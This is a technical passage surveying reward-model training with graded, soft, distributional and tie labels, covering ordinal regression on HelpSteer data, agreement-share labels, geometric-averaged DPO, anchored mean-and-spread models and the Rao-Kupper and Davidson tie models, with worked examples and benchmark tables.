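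A more serious assumption is that everyone shares one set of thresholds. This is doubtful for HelpSteer3, where the grades cluster differently from one subset to another. Cattelan describes older models that let thresholds vary with the judge's characteristics. A reward model could similarly learn separate thresholds for each labelling company, with a few extra parameters.

In HelpSteer, the label 0 comes from averaging opposed votes, since annotators had no tie option. Afsharrad and colleagues still treat it as a grade like the others and include these pairs in their seven-label model. The thresholds therefore describe averages of three filtered votes rather than how any one annotator uses the scale.

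### Six comparisons with the hand-set losses

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral and Zephyr. They trained each on HelpSteer2 and again on HelpSteer3, using six losses: the likelihood loss with symmetric and with asymmetric thresholds, the all-threshold loss, and the margin, scaled and soft-label losses. They tested the results on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark with similar categories. The symmetric likelihood loss did best overall. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of the best hand-set loss in each setting:

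| Training data and base model | RewardBench: likelihood | RewardBench: best hand-set | RM-Bench: likelihood | RM-Bench: best hand-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 84.3 | 80.2 (margin) | 65.1 | 65.7 (margin) |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 77.9 | 80.0 (scaled) | 64.7 | 63.0 (scaled) |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 80.7 (soft label) | 63.7 | 62.7 (soft label) |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.7 | 80.5 (soft label) | 67.6 | 67.3 (scaled) |
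| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 74.9 | 75.6 (scaled) | 60.1 | 62.0 (margin) |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 76.4 | 73.0 (scaled) | 61.5 | 60.9 (margin) |

The likelihood loss beats all three hand-set losses in three of six settings on RewardBench and four of six on RM-Bench. It loses on both benchmarks with Mistral on HelpSteer3, and it is almost four points behind soft labels on RewardBench with Zephyr on HelpSteer2.

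This comparison is demanding because a developer can't know in advance which hand-set loss will perform best. Averaged over the six settings, the likelihood loss scores 78.5% on RewardBench, against 76.8% for the scaled loss, the best of the other three. On RM-Bench it scores 63.8%, against 62.8% for the margin loss. The likelihood loss is therefore a reasonable default, though its lead is small.

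Even this lead is uncertain, because every result comes from a single training seed. The asymmetric version scores 3.4 points lower on average than the symmetric one on RewardBench. Three extra parameters in a network with billions are unlikely to cause that much overfitting, so unstable training or chance is a better explanation. Either could also produce most of the gaps in the table. The paper reports two scores for the same noise-free setup on the hardest part of RM-Bench, 48.7% in the main comparison and 41.8% in a later test.

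Wang and colleagues note in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that correct mathematical answers in RewardBench tend to be formatted differently from incorrect ones, so a model may gain or lose points for reasons unrelated to quality.

### Smaller errors and noisy labels

A reward model that scores a wrong answer slightly above the right one may do less harm in reinforcement learning than one that scores it far above. Afsharrad and colleagues used Llama and HelpSteer2 to compare an ordinal model, trained with the symmetric likelihood loss, with a model trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The Bradley-Terry model misranked 433 of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, and the ordinal model misranked 282. In the misranked pairs, the wrong answer scored higher by an average of 3.83 with the Bradley-Terry model and 0.50 with the ordinal model. The largest gaps were about 20 and 2.5, respectively.

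The researchers present the 87% drop in average error size as evidence of better calibration. But the error sizes are raw reward differences, and the two models use different scales. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't limit the size of its model's scores, while the penalty on the thresholds holds down the ordinal model's scores. Dividing every Bradley-Terry score by 8 would leave all the rankings unchanged and cut the average error to 0.48. A fair test would first put both models' scores on a common scale. The drop in the number of errors doesn't depend on scale, but the Bradley-Terry loss used for comparison ignores grades.

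The researchers also damaged the HelpSteer2 training labels in two ways. "Shift" noise moved a label one grade up or down with equal probability. Random noise replaced it with any of the seven labels. RewardBench accuracy, in percent, changed as follows:

| Share of labels altered | Shift noise | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
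| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

Shift noise did little harm even when it affected every label. Afsharrad and colleagues call this noise systematic and say that the learned thresholds absorb the bias, but shifts up and down are equally likely, so for most labels there is no bias to absorb. The noise also rarely changes which answer wins, since it turns "slightly better" into either a tie or "better". A truly systematic error, such as one company's annotators exaggerating every preference, would be a harder and more relevant test. Afsharrad and colleagues did not run the noise tests on the hand-set losses, so these results can't show that ordinal regression is more robust than those losses.

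A model trained with half its labels replaced at random still reached 75.7%, which suggests that occasional careless annotation does limited damage.

### Can the model predict the grade?

An ordinal model can also predict which grade annotators gave a pair. Afsharrad and colleagues say in their main text that the symmetric likelihood model predicts about 55% of grades exactly and 85% to within one grade. Those figures come from HelpSteer3 validation data, which the researchers also used to choose checkpoints. On the 448 pairs of the HelpSteer2 test set, the results were much lower:

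| Method | Exact grade | Within one grade | Average error in grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled loss, thresholds added afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |
| Margin loss, thresholds added afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
| Soft labels, thresholds added afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Symmetric likelihood, thresholds learned jointly | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |

The two sets of figures come from different datasets as well as different splits, so the drop does not directly measure overfitting. A better measure is the same model's performance on its HelpSteer2 training data, where it predicted 60.2% of grades exactly, twice the test figure.

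A useful baseline is to guess 0 for every pair. Judging by the labels across HelpSteer2, this guess would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one grade about 55% of the time. The ordinal model clearly beats this baseline, but by less than eight percentage points on exact grades.

All three models with added thresholds do worse than this constant guess on both measures. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that thresholds and rewards must be learned together, but such poor results suggest a problem with how they added the thresholds. They froze each reward model and fitted thresholds to its reward differences on its own training data, where a model separates pairs more cleanly than on new ones. They also did not fit a scale factor, so very large rewards could not be scaled down. A stronger test would fit both the thresholds and the scale on held-out pairs.

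The paper also treats two rules for choosing the predicted grade as equivalent, but they can give different grades. One picks the interval that contains d, which gives +1 for the running pair. The other picks the most probable label, which is +2 because the +2 interval is wider. The interval rule always gives the median of the label distribution, so it is better for keeping the average error small, while picking the most probable label is better for exact matches.

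### Predicting a distribution of grades for each answer

An ordered logit model gives each answer one score and derives a distribution over labels for the pair. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead gives each answer its own distribution over quality grades. The method prompts a language model to rate an answer from 1 to 9, takes the probabilities the model assigns to the nine digits as its next token, and rescales them to sum to 1.

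The first answer's win probability is the chance that a grade drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn independently from the second answer's. Suppose the first answer is equally likely to deserve a 6 or a 7, and the second a 5 or a 6. A 7 always wins and a 6 wins half the time, so the win probability is 0.75, the same as for the running pair. The loss for a recorded win is again −log 0.75 = 0.288. The remaining 0.25 is the chance that both answers deserve a 6, whereas in the Bradley-Terry model it is the chance that the second answer wins.

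The basic method needs only ordinary winner labels from annotators, and the model outputs the grades. A hard label still sets the target probability at 1, so training pushes the two answers' grade distributions apart until they no longer overlap, though the scores can't leave the range from 1 to 9. The method ranks answers by their average grade, because using the most probable grade produces too many ties.

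A distribution can also have two peaks. For the draft that explains the student's illness in detail, it could put half its weight on a high grade and half on a low one, because some people value candour and others value privacy. The researchers see this as an advantage over a single score, but data with one winner per pair contains little direct evidence of such a split. Their calibration test compares the model's confidence with verified quality labels, so it doesn't show whether the spread matches disagreement among people.

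An optional second stage, region flooding tuning, does use extra labels, which mark each answer as good, normal or bad. Training then steers the answer's probability toward grades 7 to 9, 4 to 6 or 1 to 3, respectively. This can separate two good apologies from two useless replies, which the reward difference alone cannot distinguish. For general prompts, GPT-4o supplied most of these labels, with manual corrections for checkable tasks such as mathematics. For role-play dialogues, six human experts labelled the answers, and a label counted only if at least two agreed.

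With the same 32-billion-parameter base model, the distribution method scored 1.1 to 2.1 points higher than a Bradley-Terry loss across the benchmarks tested. Adding the quality labels raised accuracy from 66.1% to 67.3% on PPE-Correctness, a benchmark of answers that can be checked for correctness, but lowered it from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. The researchers suspect errors in the GPT-4o labels.

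The role-play tests, with a smaller model and the experts' labels, give a clearer picture of where the gains come from. These are overall scores, in percent:

| Method | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by quality gap | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Distribution over grades | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Distribution with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

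The weighted Bradley-Terry loss counts a pair up to ten times as heavily when the experts' labels are further apart. It nearly matches the plain distribution method, which doesn't use those labels. Using both the distribution and the labels adds another one to two points. The exact boundaries between good, normal and bad mattered little. In a separate test with the 32-billion-parameter model, using uneven regions on a scale from 0 to 9 changed the overall score by only 0.1 points.

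## Reading a grade as the share of people who agree

Ordinal regression uses the data to learn where one grade ends and the next begins. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead propose defining each grade before annotation starts. They would tell annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that answer. The grade is then an estimate of a probability, so a developer can use 0.75 directly as a soft label. The hand-set soft labels described earlier had no such definition.

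### Labels that are right on average

Write p for the share of people who prefer the first answer, and z for the label an annotator gives. A clear preference for the first answer is z = 1, a clear preference for the second is z = 0, and weaker grades and ties lie between. Liu and colleagues assume that labels are unbiased, meaning that they equal the true share on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid x, y_1, y_2] = p.$$

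Individual annotators may be wrong as long as their errors cancel out. Liu and colleagues defend this with the "wisdom of the crowd", the observation that the average of many guesses is often close to the truth even when most of them are not. Hard labels meet this condition automatically if annotators are a random sample of the population and vote for the answer they prefer. For graded labels it is an assumption, because each annotator has to estimate what other people would choose.

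The soft-label loss is linear in its target z, so its average over many labels equals the loss for the average label. If the labels for the running pair average 0.75, the reward difference d settles at log 3 whether the annotators chose from two options or five. Finer labels can only reduce the noise during training.

With hard labels, the running pair gets a 1 with probability 0.75 and a 0 with probability 0.25, so the variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. If annotators can also enter 0.5, half of them could choose 1 and half 0.5. The average is still 0.75, but every label is now only 0.25 away from it, and the variance falls to 0.0625. Liu and colleagues construct labels this way in general. When p lies between two neighbouring levels, they draw one of those two, with probabilities that make the average equal p. The last column below gives the slope of the loss at d = log 3, which is σ(d) −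 z:

| Available labels | Labels for the running pair | Variance | Slope at d = log 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 (75%) or 0 (25%) | 0.1875 | −0.25 or +0.75 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 (50%) or 0.5 (50%) | 0.0625 | −0.25 or +0.25 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 0.8 (83%) or 0.5 (17%) | 0.0125 | −0.05 or +0.25 |
| The exact share | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging three independent hard labels also gives a variance of 0.0625, so one three-level label of this kind is as precise as three hard labels, and one five-level label is as precise as fifteen.

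These are the best cases. If a share t of annotators enter 0.5 and the average stays at 0.75, the variance is 0.1875 − t/4, so a tie button reduces the variance only if annotators use it. The share t can be at most one half.

Liu and colleagues prove a more general result about Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit pure noise. Give each of n training pairs a random sign ε, either +1 or −1, and find the model whose losses line up best with the signs:

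$$\mathcal{R}_n(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{r}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i\, L_{\text{soft}}(d_i, z_i)\right].$$

Here "sup" means the highest value that any reward model r in the family can reach, and d_i is the reward difference that r gives to pair i. A smaller complexity gives a stronger guarantee that a model's loss on its training pairs will be close to its loss on new ones. Let z be a fine label and z′ a coarse one made by randomly rounding z without changing its average. Then

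$$\mathbb{E}[z' \mid z] = z \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathcal{R}_n(z) \le \mathcal{R}_n(z').$$

The proof again uses the linearity of the loss, which makes the loss for a fine label equal to the average loss over the coarse labels it could round to. A single model has to fit this average when the labels are fine, whereas the best-fitting model for coarse labels can differ with each outcome of the rounding. By Jensen's inequality, the maximum of an average is never larger than the average of the maxima.

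The labels in the table meet this condition. Rounding each 0.8 up to 1 with probability 0.6, and otherwise down to 0.5, turns the five-level labels into the three-level ones. Replacing each 0.5 with 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss then gives the hard labels.

The theorem doesn't quantify how much a finer scale helps, and its guarantee is for a whole family of models, so it doesn't establish the accuracy of any one of them. It also depends on unbiased labels, because a precise but biased label reliably moves the gap between scores to the wrong value.

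### When everyone agrees that the difference is small

The assumption fails for the two drafts that differ by one misspelled word. Everyone prefers the clean draft, so p = 1. No label can exceed 1, so the average is 1 only if every annotator enters 1. If they all enter "slightly better" instead, the average is 0.75, and collecting more labels won't correct it because they would all have the same error.

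An annotator who followed the instruction literally would avoid the error by realising that everyone prefers the clean draft and giving it the strongest grade. The label would then correctly estimate agreement, but it would no longer record that the difference hardly matters. Under the same instruction, an annotator who values privacy and is judging the draft that describes the student's illness would have to report what most people want, even if they themselves want the opposite.

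Grades that annotators have already given can't be reinterpreted as the share of people who agree. HelpSteer annotators, for example, were supposed to choose "slightly better" when the difference between answers was minor. Khorasani and colleagues tested how well grades predict agreement in HelpSteer3. They withheld one annotator's judgement on each pair where the others preferred the same answer, then checked whether the withheld judgement favoured that answer too. It did in 96.35% of 3,236 cases when the others' average grade was between 1 and 1.5, and in all 3,929 cases when the average was higher.

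Stronger grades predicted more agreement, but agreement at the weakest grade was far higher than a 75% share implies. If each annotator independently preferred one answer with probability 0.75, then when two annotators agreed, a third annotator would side with them only 70% of the time.

These figures exaggerate agreement, however, because Nvidia's filter had already removed pairs with widely spread annotations. In the remaining pairs, annotators could disagree only between +1 and −1, so agreement at the higher grades had to be 100%. Agreement on slight preferences is probably lower than 96% in unfiltered data, though these counts don't show by how much.

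The reverse mistake is to read agreement as strength of preference. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected answer in both cases, so a Bradley-Terry model gives the two improvements the same value. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm trained only on winner labels can always find the model that a developer would prefer. Suppose one model avoids the medical error and another has slightly better style on two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far more valuable. If all three results were nearly unanimous, knowing the exact share of people who preferred each winner would not help.

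Whitfill and Slocum measured the strength of preferences by asking five annotators how much of a fixed budget they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements, and the annotators reported that naming a price took about 6–10% longer than just choosing the better answer. One pair that received a high price contained a full explanation of data structures and an answer that was only the error text "#NAME?". A pair that received a low price contained two accurate descriptions of the nuclear family.

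A model trained on the prices predicted new prices with a squared error 55.92% lower than a model trained by DPO on the winners. Part of that advantage may arise because only the first model learned the scale of the prices. Whitfill and Slocum also argue against Bradley-Terry on the grounds that the prices don't follow a logistic distribution. But Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise in repeated judgements of one pair, and their plot pools prices from many pairs.

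In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) assume less about how agreement relates to preference strength. They treat agreement and response time as noisy signals of strength and use only their order, and only within groups where they are comparable, such as one annotator's response times. Within each group, they rank the comparisons from strongest to weakest and place an artificial entry with a score of 0 at the bottom. Training then adjusts the rewards so that the reward gaps between paired responses reproduce this ranking.

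Suppose a group contains the running pair, with 75% agreement and a gap of log 3, and another pair with 90% agreement and a gap of log 9. The model gives the other pair a probability of 9/(9 + 3 + 1) of ranking first, and the running pair a probability of 3/(3 + 1) of then ranking above the zero entry. The product, 0.52, is the probability of the whole ranking, and the loss is its negative logarithm. For a group with only one comparison, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched Bradley-Terry with 61–83% as much data. Using only the order protects against a distorted scale but not against a signal that puts pairs in the wrong order, so the misspelled draft still ranks near the top if agreement is the signal.

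### Training on labels from a reward model

To test finer labels, Liu and colleagues replaced the human population with a Skywork reward model. They divided the model's reward difference for each pair by 20/3 and applied the sigmoid to get a "true" share. The running pair would need Skywork scores about 7.3 points apart to get a share of 0.75. They then used their two-point construction to draw binary, three-level and five-level labels from these shares. The five levels were 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. A fourth set, the oracle labels, used the exact shares.

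Finer labels produced better reward models, both on new pairs like those in training and on pairs from other datasets. The variance calculation predicts this result, because labels made this way are unbiased by construction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that noise of this kind matters in training. But because no people labelled the pairs, it doesn't show whether people can estimate what share of a population would agree with them.

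The researchers also varied the proportion of ties, each labeled 0.5, from 0% to 100% of the training data, and found that including some ties helped. A dataset made up only of ties can't teach a ranking, since a model that gives every answer the same score fits it perfectly. Ties become useful alongside wins because they keep the scores of two similar answers close together while training on other pairs changes their scores. On other datasets the gains from adding ties were small and uneven, so the results don't point to an ideal proportion. The next section covers models that give ties their own probability.

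### Geometric averaging in DPO

A developer can also use shares to train a language model directly. The simplest method, conservative DPO, applies the soft-label loss to DPO's implicit reward difference. It weights the loss for a win by the first answer by p and the loss for a win by the second by 1 − p, then adds them. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes mixing the answers' probabilities instead of the losses.

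Standard DPO compares the probability of the winning answer with that of the losing one. The geometric method replaces the winner's probability with a weighted geometric average of both, π(y₁)ᵖπ(y₂)¹⁻ᵖ, and swaps the weights for the loser. It does this for the model being trained and for the reference model. After taking logarithms, most of the terms combine and the only change is a factor of 2p − 1:

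$$ L_{\text{geo}} = -\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,d\big).$$

For the running pair, p = 0.75 and the factor is 0.5. The slopes with respect to d are:

| Reward difference d | DPO with a hard label | Mixed losses | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| log 3 ≈ 1.10 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.18 |
| log 9 ≈ 2.20 | −0.10 | +0.15 | −0.13 |
| log 99 ≈ 4.60 | −0.01 | +0.24 | −0.05 |

At p = 0.75, the mixed loss and geometric averaging both start with half the gradient of DPO. The mixed loss widens the gap d between the two implicit rewards until it reaches log 3, and narrows it if it goes further. Geometric averaging keeps widening the gap, and at wide gaps it pushes harder than DPO with a hard label, because halving d delays the point at which the sigmoid levels off. The share therefore controls how fast the model learns from a pair, but the model isn't trained to reproduce it.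 At p = 0.5, the mixed loss pulls the two rewards together, whereas the geometric loss has a slope of zero everywhere, so the pair has no effect on training.

This makes geometric averaging less sensitive to what a label means. A label of 0.75 on the misspelled draft would slow learning without teaching the model that a quarter of people like the misspelling. But for the same reason, a developer can't use the trained model's implicit rewards to work out how many people prefer an answer.

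The researchers trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model, on labels from the larger PaLM 2-L. They asked the larger model which answer was preferable and used the probability it gave to each option, averaged over both orders of the answers. The hard labels for DPO came from the same probabilities. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the trained model's answer beat one from PaLM 2-L:

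| Training data | DPO | Mixed losses | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Plans for daily tasks | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
| Plans, without labels of 0.8 or more | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 |
| Plans, with more low-confidence labels | 82.8 | 73.2 | 84.3 |

Geometric averaging beat DPO by 1.5 to 2.7 points in every setting. The mixed loss did worst where most labels were far from 1. PaLM 2-L supplied the labels and the opposing answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows how well each method learned one model's preferences, not how well it handles disagreement among people.

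The mixed loss did best on average at a different task, predicting which of two answers PaLM 2-L would prefer. The researchers explain this with a toy problem with 100 possible actions. The mixed loss learned accurate preferences, but its most probable choice was still a low-reward action that appeared many times in the training data. DPO and geometric averaging exaggerated the reward gaps enough to make a better action the most probable.

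A developer could also move the peak by multiplying the accurate rewards by a constant, or in DPO by lowering β, which lets the model move further from its starting point. The poor results for the mixed loss may therefore be due as much to β as to soft labels. On the planning data, DPO worked best with β = 0.1 and geometric averaging with β = 0.3. The larger β offsets the factor 2p − 1 on clear pairs and leaves close pairs with little influence.

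### Several votes per pair and a spread for each answer

The most direct way to estimate the share of people who agree is to ask several people. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, count each annotator's vote, give half a vote to each side for a tie, and divide by the total. They discard even splits. "Clearly better" and "slightly better" both count as one vote, so the label measures agreement and the annotators' grades don't affect it.

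Nobody has to guess what others think, but the estimate is coarse. If three people judge the running pair and nobody calls it a tie, the label can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and its variance is 0.0625, the same as for one ideal three-level label. A label of 0.75 can come from three votes for the first answer and one for the second, or from two votes for the first and two ties, so it doesn't show whether people disagreed or were undecided.

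A developer could also keep the four votes as four separate hard-labelled records. For a fixed model, the average loss and gradient are the same as with one soft label of 0.75. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares these two ways of training on the same votes and reports that they can lead to different regions of the network's parameter space.

A Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by moving two scores closer together. Fang and colleagues instead have the reward model predict a mean r and a standard deviation s for each answer. They assume that the value people see in an answer follows a normal distribution, so the first answer wins with probability

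$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In principle, the spread s could separate an answer that everyone finds decent from one that some people love and others dislike.

Comparisons alone can't determine the spread, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the win probabilities unchanged. Adding a constant to every mean also leaves them unchanged. Khorasani and colleagues' prompt scale has a similar ambiguity, since a large gap on a noisy prompt gives the same choices as a small gap on a less noisy one.

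Fang and colleagues resolve this with anchors, two fixed quality thresholds that each answer either reaches or misses. In effect, the anchors sort answers into bad, normal and good. Let the thresholds be −1 and 1. Both of the following models give the running pair a win probability of 0.75, but they differ in how often each answer should reach the thresholds:

| Means | Standard deviation of each answer | First answer reaches −1 / 1 | Second answer reaches −1 / 1 |
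|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0 | 1 | 97% / 48% | 84% / 16% |
| 1.91 and 0 | 2 | 93% / 68% | 69% / 31% |

The two percentages for an answer determine its mean r and standard deviation s. If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals those percentages, then s = 2/(z₁ − z₂) and r = −1 + s z₁. For the second answer in the top row, z₁ is about 1 and z₂ about −1, so s is about 1 and r about 0. In simulations with known true values, the model with anchors recovered both the means and the standard deviations.

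For real data, the researchers took the anchors from models instead of people. They scored each answer with a Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek language models and placed the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. Each answer therefore has one fixed label per threshold, not a share of people who think it good enough. The spread that the model learns from these labels partly reflects how hard they are to predict, which is different from human disagreement.

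Fang and colleagues trained models on four datasets. Three contain human votes. In the fourth, PersonalLLM, the ten "annotators" are reward models. For the smallest base model, with 1 billion parameters, accuracy on RewardBench was as follows, in percent:

| Training data | Bradley-Terry, majority label | Bradley-Terry, soft label | Mean and spread, no anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek anchors (Pro / Flash) |
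|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 58.6 | 44.7 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 55.6 / 58.6 |
| HelpSteer2 | 73.5 | 72.2 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 73.5 / 72.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | 64.8 | 69.1 | 65.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 / 71.5 |
| PersonalLLM | 68.6 | 71.3 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 / 70.3 |

Soft labels alone raised accuracy on two datasets and lowered it on the other two. But on every dataset except HelpSteer2, the Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels had a lower cross-entropy than the one trained on majority labels, which means it was less often confidently wrong. On PersonalLLM, cross-entropy fell from 1.28 to 0.72, though guessing 50% for every pair would have scored 0.69.

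Predicting a spread without anchors did not reliably help. Skywork anchors gave the best accuracy on all four datasets, with a tie on PersonalLLM, but the gain was large only on MultiPref. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the best anchored model was at most 1.2 points ahead of the best model without anchors. With an 8-billion-parameter base model trained on HelpSteer2, the version without anchors beat two of the three versions with them.

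The anchors also add information about quality, which could raise accuracy even if the spread were useless. Skywork's model scores 93.1% on RewardBench, well above any model trained with its labels. Copying the model that supplied the anchors can't be the full explanation, because a 3-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer3 with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 83.8%, while Flash itself scored 81.7%. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same anchor labels would have helped separate the effect of this information from that of the spread, but the comparison did not include one.

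When the researchers ranked a language model's answers by a low quantile of the predicted distribution, which penalises answers with a wide spread, a separate reward model scored the selected answers higher.

A normal distribution has only one peak, however, and real disagreement may have more. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that opinions often form clusters or opposing camps in the repeated ratings of HelpSteer2 and the repeated comparisons of MultiPref. If half of people want the candour of the draft that describes the student's illness and the other half would never send it, a mean and a spread would still suggest that most people find it acceptable.

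## Training on ties as a third outcome

A soft label of 0.5 treats a tie as half a win and half a loss. Statisticians in the 1960s instead developed models that give ties their own probability, and researchers have used these models in training language models since 2024.

Developers more often avoid ties, as Meta did when it filtered the pairs for Llama 3. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a second example, Qwen2, whose developers sampled several answers to each prompt and paired the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest, so close pairs rarely arose. Both methods give DPO the clear winners it needs, but they throw away judgements that cost money to collect.

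### Rao and Kupper: a judge who misses small differences

Rao and Kupper (1967) started from the noisy judge of the Bradley-Terry model, who perceives the reward difference d plus a random error. They added a limit on perception. If the perceived difference is within a distance α of zero, the judge can't tell the answers apart and declares a tie. The three outcomes then have probabilities

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{loss}) = \sigma(-d-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(\text{win}) - P(\text{loss}),$$

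where "win" means that the first answer wins. The usual parameter is ν = e^α. With ν = 1 there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Chen and colleagues set ν = 3, so that two equally good answers tie half the time. The limit α is then log 3, the same as the reward difference in the running example. In that example, the first answer wins with probability σ(0) = 0.50, the second wins with probability σ(−log 9) = 0.10, and they tie with probability 0.40.

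This is the ordered logit model with three labels and thresholds at −α and α, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out. Glenn and David had already added such a threshold to a similar model with normally distributed errors in 1960.

### Davidson: keeping the odds of a win

Davidson (1970) started from Luce's choice axiom instead of a theory of perception. The axiom requires the odds of a win against a loss to equal the ratio of the two answers' strengths, where an answer with reward r has strength λ = e^r. For the running pair, this ratio is 3. The Rao-Kupper model violates the axiom because it gives a win probability of 0.50 and a loss probability of 0.10, so its odds are 5.

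To satisfy the axiom, write P(win) = cλ₁ and P(loss) = cλ₂ for some number c. Davidson also wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of these two probabilities, so P(tie) = 2νc√(λ₁λ₂). The three must add up to 1, which fixes c and gives

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-d/2}\,P(\text{win}).$$

Setting ν = 0 gives the Bradley-Terry model. With ν = 1, two equal answers tie half the time, and the running pair has a win probability of 0.40, a tie probability of 0.46 and a loss probability of 0.13.

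With ν = 1, the win probability simplifies to σ(d/2)². This is the probability that two independent Bradley-Terry judges, each perceiving only half the reward difference, both choose the first answer. The tie probability is the probability that they disagree.

The two models agree on equal answers and diverge as the gap grows:

| Reward difference d | Rao-Kupper, ν = 3: win / tie / loss | Davidson, ν = 1: win / tie / loss |
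|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.25 |
| log 3 ≈ 1.10 | 0.50 / 0.40 / 0.10 | 0.40 / 0.46 / 0.13 |
| log 9 ≈ 2.20 | 0.75 / 0.21 / 0.04 | 0.56 / 0.38 / 0.06 |
| log 99 ≈ 4.60 | 0.97 / 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.83 / 0.17 / 0.01 |

In Davidson's model, the probability of a tie falls slowly as the gap in quality between two answers grows. If equally good answers tie half the time, the model still gives a one-in-six chance of a tie when the first answer is so much better that a Bradley-Terry model, which doesn't allow ties, would give it a 99% chance of being chosen.

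### When discarding ties distorts the scores

Suppose the true gap for the running pair is log 3, or about 1.10, and 100 people judge it exactly as the Rao-Kupper model predicts, so that 50 choose the first answer, 10 choose the second and 40 declare a tie. If a developer discards the ties, the count is 50 to 10, and minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss gives a gap of log 5, or about 1.61, which is too large. If the developer splits the ties evenly between the answers, the count is 70 to 30 and the gap is about 0.85, which is too small.

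If people follow Davidson's model and favour the first answer 3 to 1, discarding ties does no harm, because the remaining votes keep that ratio. Splitting ties evenly between the two answers halves the gap when ν, the model's tie parameter, is 1.

| Treatment of ties | Gap if people follow Rao-Kupper | Gap if people follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 1.61 | 1.10 |
| Split them evenly | 0.85 | 0.55 |
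| Fit the matching tie model | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Whether discarding ties distorts the scores therefore depends on how people decide to call a tie. One tie parameter may not be enough in either model, since *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) finds that the tie rate varies between pairs of chatbots in ways that a single ν can't capture.

The table assumes many votes on one pair. Most training sets have one label per pair, so discarding a tie removes the whole pair.

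### What the tie loss does

As before, the loss for each label is the negative logarithm of its probability. For a tie under Rao-Kupper, the probability factorises and the loss is

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\log\sigma(d-\alpha) - \log\sigma(-d-\alpha) - \log(\nu^2-1).$$

The first two terms are margin losses in opposite directions. One pushes the first answer ahead of the second by more than α, the other pushes the second ahead of the first, and they cancel at d = 0. Davidson's tie loss also has its minimum there, and so does the soft-label loss with a target of 0.5. They differ in how hard they pull:

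| Reward difference d | Soft label of 0.5 | Rao-Kupper tie | Davidson tie | Hard label for the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| log 3 ≈ 1.10 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.13 | −0.25 |
| log 9 ≈ 2.20 | +0.40 | +0.71 | +0.25 | −0.10 |
| log 99 ≈ 4.60 | +0.49 | +0.97 | +0.41 | −0.01 |

The entries are slopes with respect to d, and a positive slope narrows the gap. Two interchangeable apologies should get equal scores. But an annotator may also enter a tie because they can't check whether the university accepts work five or ten days late, and all three losses then narrow the gap between the right answer and the wrong one.

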